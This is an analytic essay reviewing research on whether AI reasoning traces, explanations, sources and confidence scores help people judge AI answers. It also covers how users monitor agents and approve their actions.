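In a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), cited by Puppart and Aru, clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were extremely familiar with it. But the two groups may also have differed in other ways that could explain the result, such as age or confidence in their own judgment.

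Another study by Fernandes and colleagues points the other way. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people at every skill level overestimated how well they had done on tasks with ChatGPT, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated themselves more. Knowing about AI may make people feel able to catch its errors without making them better at catching them. However, the study measured how people judge their own performance, and someone can be overconfident without accepting more wrong answers.

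People who know about AI in general may still know nothing about reasoning traces. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, people already familiar with traces were no better than others at identifying which sentences had influenced later ones. Barez and colleagues estimate that many AI researchers present step-by-step reasoning as a way to interpret a model. Comparing experts with laypeople is therefore a poor test of whether this belief causes misplaced trust, because the experts may share it.

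### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people that traces may be unfaithful changes which answers they accept. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends that AI literacy programmes correct the misconception, citing evidence that users often don't know that explanations can be unfaithful. It is not yet known whether this would reduce overreliance. The study with the fictitious chatbot comes closest to testing this, but its videos weren't about explanations, it used no traces, and every participant saw an explanation.

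A better experiment would vary the belief and the trace independently. Half of the participants would learn that a trace can omit what drove the answer, and the other half would read an equally long text on another subject. Within each half, some would see answers with traces and others would see the same answers without them. Everyone would judge as many right answers as wrong ones.

The groups without traces are essential, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people who receive no warning accept 50% of wrong answers without a trace and 60% with one. The warning could then work in either of two ways:

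| Wrong answers accepted | Without a trace | With a trace | Added by the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Warning, if the belief was the cause | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Warning, if it only makes people suspicious of AI | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

In both cases, the warning lowers acceptance of wrong answers with traces from 60% to 50%. If everyone in the experiment saw a trace, the results would look identical. The effect of the belief is the difference between the two increases:

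effect of the belief = (increase from the trace without the warning) − (increase from the trace with the warning)

This is 10 points in the first case and zero in the second. The researchers would need to do the same calculation for right answers, because a warning that made people ignore good and bad reasoning equally would not make them better judges.

Such an experiment would need about 780 judgments of wrong answers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. If each person judged four wrong answers, as in Palod's experiment, that would be nearly 200 people per group, compared with Palod's 25. The real number would probably be higher, because judgments by the same person tend to be similar.

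The researchers could also show everyone the same post-hoc explanation and tell only half of them, truthfully, that a different model wrote it after the answer was produced. If people accept answers because they believe the text is the thinking that produced them, this information should make the explanation less persuasive. If they accept answers because the text is fluent or well argued, it should make little difference.

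Researchers could use Anthropic's published caution about visible thinking as the warning, and compare its effect with that of the company's current help page, which recommends the thinking section for verification, so that the experiment tests wording real users might read. They would also have to ask participants afterwards what they thought the trace was. If the warning failed to change this belief, as Stone's news stories failed to change beliefs about minds, the experiment could not show whether the belief affects trust.

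## Which ways of showing reasoning help people check it?

Checking an answer takes effort, which people can avoid by accepting the answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain from being right. If so, an explanation will reduce overreliance only when it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem from scratch.

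### The cost of checking

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether 8,633 is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. In the trace, the chatbot tries one divisor after another until it finds that 8,633 = 89 × 97. Finding this by hand could take 24 divisions, but the reader can confirm it with one multiplication and ignore the rest of the trace.

Now suppose the number is 8,641 and the chatbot correctly answers that it is prime. This time the trace lists 24 divisions that each left a remainder, and the reader would have to repeat them all to be sure. The trace is as detailed as the other one but saves the reader almost no work.

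*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) claims that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld reviewed experiments on 29 decision tasks for cases where a person with an AI did better than either did alone. This happened in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did as well with just the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so their review illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

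They also consider faithfulness mostly irrelevant to decisions of this kind. The factors 89 and 97 would be just as useful if the model had found them in a way the trace didn't mention, so an unfaithful trace can still help someone check an answer.

An explanation that doesn't make checking easier may even replace checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small eye-tracking study, found that people who saw explanations of an AI's advice looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. It detected no change in how often they accepted the advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, much of the extra reliance that explanations produced was on wrong predictions.

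### When a displayed path exposes the mistake

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. In most of the experiments the AI was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong.

A highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares). It made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25, where people could more easily find the exit themselves. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") described the same path but did not reduce overreliance in mazes of any size. Readers had to trace each direction on the maze before they could notice that the path crossed a wall.

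In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Money also mattered. People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. A simplified version of the trade-off is:

value of checking = (chance that the AI is wrong × reward for a right answer) − cost of the check

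If the AI is wrong one time in five, and checking always reveals the mistake and leads to the right answer, then checking is worth an average of 10 cents with the larger bonus but only 0.2 cents with the smaller one, minus the effort in each case. Few people would search a large maze for the smaller amount.

Explanations were unusually likely to help in these mazes because every wrong answer came with a visible, impossible step. A reasoning trace for a wrong answer may contain no such step. Most traces are also more like the written directions than the highlighted path, because the reader has to connect the text to the problem.

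### Six layouts for the same problem

Lim and colleagues tested whether the layout of the reasoning makes errors easier to find. They recruited 50 people through university classes and gave each three problems in arithmetic, factual research or logic. Participants saw every problem in six formats, all generated by GPT-5. The researchers used only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, and then inserted an error into some of the solutions.

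| Format | Voted most helpful overall | Noticed an inserted error | Pointed to the right step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Series of sub-questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
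| General template applied to the problem | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

(Five people saw no difference in helpfulness. The column on the right step covers only those who named a step.)

Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred the planning format even though it produced more false alarms than plain steps, but the evidence for both findings is weak. The planning format won the vote by only 13 to 11. It produced false alarms in five of 26 cases (19.2%), compared with two of 26 (7.7%) for plain steps, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The false alarms also include answers of "I cannot determine", which are closer to admitting doubt than to reporting an error.

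The difference in finding the faulty step is more convincing. With plain steps, 21 of the 22 people who named a step chose the right one, compared with 12 of 21 with a plan. Perhaps a mistake in a plan reappears when the model carries the plan out, so readers have two places to point to. People did nearly as well with sub-questions as with plain steps, so added structure doesn't always make the faulty step harder to find. However, the sub-questions and template formats also contained errors in the factual problems, while the other four formats had none there, so the formats weren't compared under entirely equal conditions.

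Participants also rated whether they would verify the reasoning before using it for a real decision, from 1 (definitely) to 5 (not at all). The average rating was 1.84 for the direct answer and between 2.30 and 2.64 for the other formats. Seeing more of the reasoning may have made people slightly less inclined to look for confirmation elsewhere.

### Interactive displays

A display can make checking easier by keeping the relevant parts of the problem next to each step. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 125 American undergraduates. Each student reviewed ten solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four displays. The three interactive displays had a summary of the problem beside the solution and used one colour for each quantity throughout.

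| | Plain text | Interactive text | Code-like steps | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, more than any group managed. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment also provides little evidence about how often students mistake correct solutions for wrong ones. The figures for identifying the faulty step are better evidence, because a student can't find that step just by being suspicious.

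Students rated the interactive displays higher than plain text, and the differences in time were not significant. The researchers didn't test the summary and the colours separately from the interactive controls, so those features may have helped as much as the controls did. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, presumably a copying mistake, so its significance tests should be read with some caution.

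The diagrams in *ReTrace* made long traces easier to understand but did not help people judge answers more accurately. All 18 participants used the raw text and two kinds of diagram. They found the diagrams less demanding, and 17 preferred one of them to the raw text. But 17 people judged the model's answer correctly with the raw text, compared with 16 with one kind of diagram and 17 with the other. The problems were so easy, such as working out how many hair clips someone had sold in two months, that there was almost no room for improvement.

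Software can also search for faulty steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that flags suspicious steps and shows how steps depend on one another. In one trace, it flagged 18 steps in a row because it had wrongly rejected one true statement about sums of consecutive whole numbers. About 44% of its false positives spread from an earlier step in this way. Since the tool shows where such a series begins, a user could dismiss all 18 flags by checking that one statement, but only if they know enough mathematics.

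### Sources and contradictions

For factual questions, a reader often can't check a step without looking something up. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered eight difficult questions with the help of Theta, the fictitious chatbot that also appeared in the later study with videos. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The agreement rates give the following discrimination scores:

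| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 points |

The scores are low because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Sources still improved discrimination by 16 points compared with the answer alone, and were the only addition that lowered agreement with wrong answers. The 6-point gain from an explanation could easily be due to chance.

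Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When people did click, they spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't, though some of this gap may exist because careful people click more. People who clicked still agreed with Theta's wrong answers 63% of the time.

Explanations could also discourage people from checking answers by asking follow-up questions. When Theta gave a right answer without an explanation or sources, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 71% of the time. An explanation reduced this to 28%, and to a similar level when the answer was wrong.

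Contradictions within an explanation were a warning sign that people could spot without leaving the page. Participants agreed with 83% of wrong answers that had a consistent explanation but only 70% of those whose explanation contradicted itself. One explanation said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that work out to about half. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this study, unlike the later one with videos, a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong.

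In *PaperTrail*, participants who all held research roles at NASA edited AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, once with evidence matched to each claim and once with ordinary links to sources. When they saw the matched evidence, they trusted the AI less (3.68 compared with 4.22 out of 7) and found the display less usable, but they did not report a higher workload.

The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft's wording people kept, and found no detectable change. By this measure, someone who corrected one crucial number would appear to rely on the draft almost completely, while someone who polished its style would appear to rely on it less. The result therefore doesn't show whether people removed more errors.

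### Confidence scores

A confidence score is quick to read, though it can't show that an answer is right. It can help users decide which answers are most worth checking, provided the AI's scores are lower when it is wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compared such scores with written explanations on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing picture in a grid of shapes. One group saw a language model's explanation of its answer, and another saw the probability that an AI assigned to each option. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. A separate experiment used LSAT questions. The overall accuracy for puzzles with explanations is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

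| | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people corrected the AI's wrong answers (rejected them and found the right ones) more than twice as often with probabilities as with explanations. But a test across all four groups with AI help narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and people with probabilities also rejected more of the AI's right answers, so their overall accuracy was only 3.5 points higher. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised puzzle-solving network, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to correct than the other's.

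On the LSAT questions, explanations did far better than probabilities. The effort of checking may explain the reversal. A reader can compare a written argument directly with a written problem, but has to translate a description of shapes back into pictures, as with the written directions through a maze. The quality of the probabilities also differed. On the LSAT questions, the language model often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the probabilities did little to help people notice its errors.

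People may also have made poor use of the probabilities on the puzzles. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if people had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option had a much higher probability than the next one, and otherwise kept their own. They worked out this rule afterwards from the same participants' answers, so it might do less well with new people and puzzles.

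Explaining an AI's uncertainty may add little beyond showing the uncertainty score. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain (about 5.9 versus 5.6 out of 7). Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

### Answering first

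People who have already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's. In another experiment with visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. They could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 49%, after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

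When the AI disagreed with the students, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, but only 36% of the time if they had been most confident. Answering first may therefore protect people mainly on problems they feel they understand. The experiment can't show how much answering first helped, because no students saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The hiring experiment had the same limitation.

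Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a comparative study of "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they rely on the AI, for instance by delaying its explanation. They reduced overreliance, but people also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

Answering first also removes much of the reason for using a chatbot. A person who wants help with a difficult integral can't easily solve it beforehand, and someone who can may not need the help. Readers could instead note what a good answer should cover before they open the trace. This would be less demanding and might help them notice omissions, but none of these experiments tried it.

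### Comparing the options

| Option | Telling right from wrong | Effort | Did people like it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path in a hard maze | Fewer wrong answers accepted | Much less than solving the maze | They valued easier explanations more |
| Plain steps instead of a plan | Faulty step found more often; no clear difference in false alarms | Rated easier to understand | About as much |
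| Interactive steps or diagrams | Faulty step found more often; no gain in judging answers with ReTrace | Similar time; less demanding with ReTrace | Yes |
| Links to sources | 16 points more discrimination than the answer alone | About a minute more when people clicked | Yes, they rated the answers as better justified |
| Evidence for each claim | Not measured | Similar workload | Less usable than ordinary links |
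| Probabilities | Possibly more errors corrected on puzzles; no benefit on LSAT questions | Little to read | Rated clearest on puzzles, but not on LSAT questions |
| Forced thinking before relying on the AI | Fewer wrong answers accepted, but fewer right ones too | Extra thought or waiting | No |

The options in the table can't be ranked, because only some of the experiments measured discrimination and they used different tasks. Finding a planted error in a school mathematics problem, for example, is easier than judging medical advice. For factual questions, links to sources have the best support, since the experiment that tested them was fairly large and included equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For calculations and logic problems, plain or interactive steps are more promising, because readers already have everything they need to check them.

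Designers who add sources to a chatbot may lose some of the benefit if they also display a fluent argument for the answer. When Theta gave sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7 points.

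## Do people read and check traces in everyday use?

Participants in most experiments could hardly avoid seeing the reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues, for example, showed one group the full trace before the answer. But the Claude app shows its summary of the reasoning only after a click, and many users may read only the answer. If few people open the reasoning, or most only skim it, these experiments are weak evidence of how it affects them in ordinary use.

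### How often do people open the reasoning?

The large chatbot companies could use their own records to measure how often users open reasoning traces, but none appears to have published a figure. Such data is not hard to collect. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, collapses the sections of its reports by default, and the dataset behind *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) records when users expand them.

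Until recently, most ChatGPT users had few reasoning traces to open. According to OpenAI's Sam Altman, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025). These figures are from August 2025, so current shares may well be much higher. They also include everyone who used such a model, whether or not they looked at its reasoning.

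The closest thing to data on reasoning panels comes from a small test of a programming tool that explains possible security holes in code, described in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026). Only 6 of the 16 participants opened the optional in-depth explanation, a total of 12 times, while 12 opened short explanations of individual steps, a total of 134 times. People may ignore a long text but use a short one that appears where they have a question. However, the participants knew they were testing the tool, so they may have explored it more than they would have at work.

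People don't always read the text an AI shows them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that 87% of the participants shown an attention test hidden in an AI's explanation failed it. Even participants who looked at the explanations for only a few seconds were trying to solve the task, though the researchers had first suspected otherwise. Many succeeded after a glance at the data and the AI's suggestion, so skipping an explanation can be reasonable for someone who doesn't need it.

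People also skim AI answers and seldom open the sources. According to Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews*, the median user scrolled through 30% of the AI-written summary above Google's search results, and only 19% of mobile users and 7.4% of desktop users clicked on a citation. In an experiment with 394 Americans, *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), most participants didn't click on any source. They clicked more often when they had to expand a list of sources (0.85 times on average) than when they could preview each source by hovering over it (0.32 times). Hiding material behind a click therefore doesn't always reduce engagement, though some participants may have clicked less with previews because the previews told them enough.

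People who do read traces look for different things. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks*, some people examined the model's initial plan, others examined its key assumptions, and others watched for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Some then searched the web or compared the trace with what they already knew. Reading a trace can also make people more or less cautious about the final answer. Of the 16 people who tried the editable display in *Interactive Reasoning*, seven said it made them more cautious, seven said less cautious, and two reported no change.

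### Accepting, checking and challenging in real conversations

Chat logs show how people reply to a chatbot, but not what they read. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Ahana Biswas and Yu-Ru Lin analysed 489,283 pairs, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from 98,007 conversations in two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to take part.

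An AI model sorted the users' messages into four categories. Suppose a chatbot writes that, according to an official notice, applications close on Friday. The user's reply could be:

- **Accepting:** the user carries on without questioning the date, for instance by asking for help with the form.
- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence or confirmation, such as "Where does it say that?"
- **Challenging:** the user disputes the answer or offers a different one, such as "The notice says Monday."
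- **Not qualifying:** the answer made no claim or recommendation that anyone could check, or the reply didn't engage with it.

A message that both asked for evidence and disputed the answer counted as challenging. Users checked or challenged the answer, which Biswas and Lin call scrutiny, in 28.7% of the 368,644 qualifying pairs. A human reviewed samples of the labels and agreed with 81% of those for accepting, 89% for checking and 92% for challenging.

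Some of the saved answers included a reasoning trace. To see whether users replied differently to these, Biswas and Lin calculated ratios of the following kind, adjusted for things like the topic, the model and the length of the answer:

ratio = (challenges ÷ acceptances, with a trace) ÷ (challenges ÷ acceptances, without a trace)

If users challenged 20 answers without a trace for every 100 they accepted, a ratio of 1.38 would mean they challenged about 28 answers with a trace for every 100 they accepted. The same calculation applies to checking.

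| | Checking | Challenging | Checking ratio ÷ challenging ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1.21 | 1.28 | 0.94 |
| Conversations that began with a search for information | 1.23 | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| ShareChat | 1.32 | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| WildChat | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.16 |

When people sought information, they checked and challenged answers more often if the answers came with a reasoning trace. Checking was 1.6 percentage points more common and challenging was 4.4 points more common, so the abstract's phrase "favor challenging" does not mean that people checked less.

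In WildChat the pattern reversed. Users challenged less often after answers with a trace than after answers without one, and checked about as often. The two collections differ in their users, their mix of models and what they preserve of each answer, so it's unclear which is closer to ordinary use. Across all conversations combined, the difference between checking and challenging could easily be due to chance.

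These figures can't show that anyone read a trace, because the logs contain the trace's text but don't record whether the user opened it. A user who disputed a date after reading only the answer would look the same in the data as one who had found the mistake in the trace.

The figures also don't show that traces cause users to challenge answers. People may choose reasoning models for harder questions, on which the models make more mistakes. Adjusting for topic can't fully correct for this, because the topic label depends only on the user's first message. Reasoning models may also write their answers differently. In ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations, users scrutinised 37.6% of answers from reasoning models and 32.5% of those from other models, but the reasoning models' answers also contained expressions of uncertainty more often (46.7%, compared with 37.1%).

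A challenge also counted even if the user was wrong, so more challenges could mean that people caught more errors or that they rejected more correct answers. Nobody determined which answers in the logs were correct, so it is impossible to calculate how well users told correct answers from wrong ones.

For similar reasons, the 28.7% figure doesn't measure the share of answers that people check. A user who looked up the deadline, confirmed that it was Friday and carried on would count as accepting the answer. A user who took the answer and left isn't in the data, because every pair needs a reply. People may also be more likely to share a conversation in which they caught the chatbot making a mistake.

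Scrutiny in the logs is uneven. Among conversations with at least five qualifying replies, the top tenth had scrutiny in more than 70% of those replies. These high-scrutiny conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. Some of this scrutiny may be a reaction to failures rather than a precaution, since a wrong command may fail as soon as someone runs it, while a weak paragraph causes no error message.

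### Watching an agent work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites or editing files. It often shows what it is doing as it works, so users can stop it before a mistake spreads. In *Show o3 thinking*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user asks to see the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 because it shows "the moment the model derails" and lets the user correct it.

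Watching an agent for mistakes is tedious. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who regularly used agents. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder". But 11 also switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to plan around the wait because they couldn't predict whether it would last seconds or an hour.

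Most participants said the running account was hard to understand. One participant without a technical background relied on the agent because they couldn't evaluate what it was doing, saying, "I basically trust it."

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat panel next to the agent's. It lists decisions the agent has made that the user didn't specify, suggests ideas to explore, and answers questions about the work in progress. Sixteen other employees each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short promotional videos, and the other half built small web tools.

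| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which the participant left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Involvement in what the AI was doing (median, out of 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Even without Sidecar, people stayed on the agent's tab for more than half of the waits, but they weren't necessarily watching it. One participant kept the tab open to monitor the agent while using a phone. People switched away more in the video task, which showed little besides a loading symbol, than in the web task, where they could see the agent's reasoning and code appear. Seeing the agent's work as it happens may hold some people's attention, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

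Six participants said Sidecar helped them notice unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One said that without it, they didn't really understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface. But the researchers didn't count how many mistakes people caught or missed in either condition. Many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, so they might overlook a problem that Sidecar didn't list. Five said its novelty made it more engaging.

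Other small studies suggest that people check an agent's work selectively. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which 17 developers relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of a full review. It also describes a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output. If this loss of engagement is typical, people are more likely to miss mistakes late in a long task than early ones.

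### Choices the agent made without asking

Even a user who reads every step can miss a decision that is wrong only in their case. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a price, and the teacher confirms it matches the website. On the day of the trip, there is a surcharge because the agent had assumed all the children lived in the state. Each step looked correct, and nothing in the request ruled out the assumption.

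The researchers tested whether it helps to show the paths an agent didn't take. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each person considered two research questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For each question, they estimated the answer, saw one or more analyses by an AI agent, and estimated the answer again.

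For one question, participants saw a single analysis, which the researchers had picked because its result was the highest or lowest of nine defensible ones. For the other, they saw either three or all nine of the analyses side by side. Both displays included the agent's main decisions, the reasons for them and the code. The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's result − first estimate)

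Someone who first guesses 0, sees a result of 10 and then answers 6 gives that result a weight of 0.6. Participants gave extreme results 0.28 less weight (plausible range 0.15 to 0.41) when they saw several analyses. They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the display and found the task more demanding. Nine analyses were not clearly better than three.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the greater weight overreliance, but the single analysis was one of several reasonable ones, and the researchers had deliberately chosen an extreme one. An agent that picked a more typical analysis would have misled people less, so showing alternatives may help less in practice.

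When participants described what they would do next, only six named a specific alternative, such as another variable or statistical model. Ten more said in general terms that they would try different ones, including one who was "not sure what exactly those would entail". Seeing a list of the agent's decisions rarely led people to think of other decisions it could have made. This is similar to the difficulty of noticing a missing step in an argument, except that here the agent's account could be complete and accurate.

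### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, but the request may contain too little information for the user to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most such requests in current products show a raw command on a single line, and some show only the question "Allow this action?"

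It is hard to measure how often people approve actions without reviewing them, because software can record a click on "approve" but not whether the user read the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had automatic approval, which some people choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative (some reports evidently involved both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code that file contains. These are counts of reports, so they can't be used to work out what share of all approvals are careless.

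Frequent approval is also a poor measure of trust. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had given up reviewing an agent's information because they were short of time, tired or had too much of it to review. The researchers suggest that people who approve one request after another may do so out of habit or because they need to keep working.

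Experience changes how people supervise agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped reviewing each step and started intervening when something looked wrong. That could be a better use of their attention if they notice when to intervene, but the usage data can't show whether they do.

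People who want fewer permission requests have few good alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the five commercial agents it examined often offered only an AI reviewer, which users may have little or no control over. Users can also set rules in advance, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a warning that these may not fit later situations. Most of this research concerns programmers, who can at least read a command. Someone who asks an agent to tidy their holiday photos may not understand a request even if they read it carefully.

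### How long-term users decide when to check

Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate student researchers at an American university for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. All but one used language models, mostly ChatGPT, for tasks like writing, summarising and programming. Many distrusted the tools but kept using them, partly because they feared falling behind colleagues who used them.

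Viana and colleagues describe this continued use as a cycle:

1. **Risk:** the user notices a failure, such as an invented fact.
2. **Mitigation:** they respond with a routine for verifying answers, a different way of writing prompts, or a limit on which tasks they hand over.
3. **Justification:** they find a reason to accept the remaining risk, for instance that the tool saves time or that they only use it for certain tasks.

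The cycle starts again when users notice another failure. A hypothetical student who finds a made-up reference might start opening every reference but still accept summaries unchecked. This pattern would help explain why so much of the scrutiny in the chat logs occurs in a minority of conversations.

Users' ideas about what the chatbot is also affect this cycle. They treated it sometimes as a tool and sometimes as something like a person, depending on the risk they faced. Viana and colleagues cite earlier research in which people forgave a system's errors more easily if they saw it as a social actor that could slip up. Someone who sees an invented reference as a slip may have less reason to expect another.

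The participants were researchers, whose work depends on accuracy, so they probably check more than most people do. Reasoning displays weren't among the four main themes of the interviews, so the study can't show whether a trace ever led a participant to check.

Habits like these protect people only from the kinds of failure they have noticed. A user who has never caught a chatbot leaving out an important condition has no reason to look for missing conditions, and may take the lack of known failures as evidence that the answers are complete.
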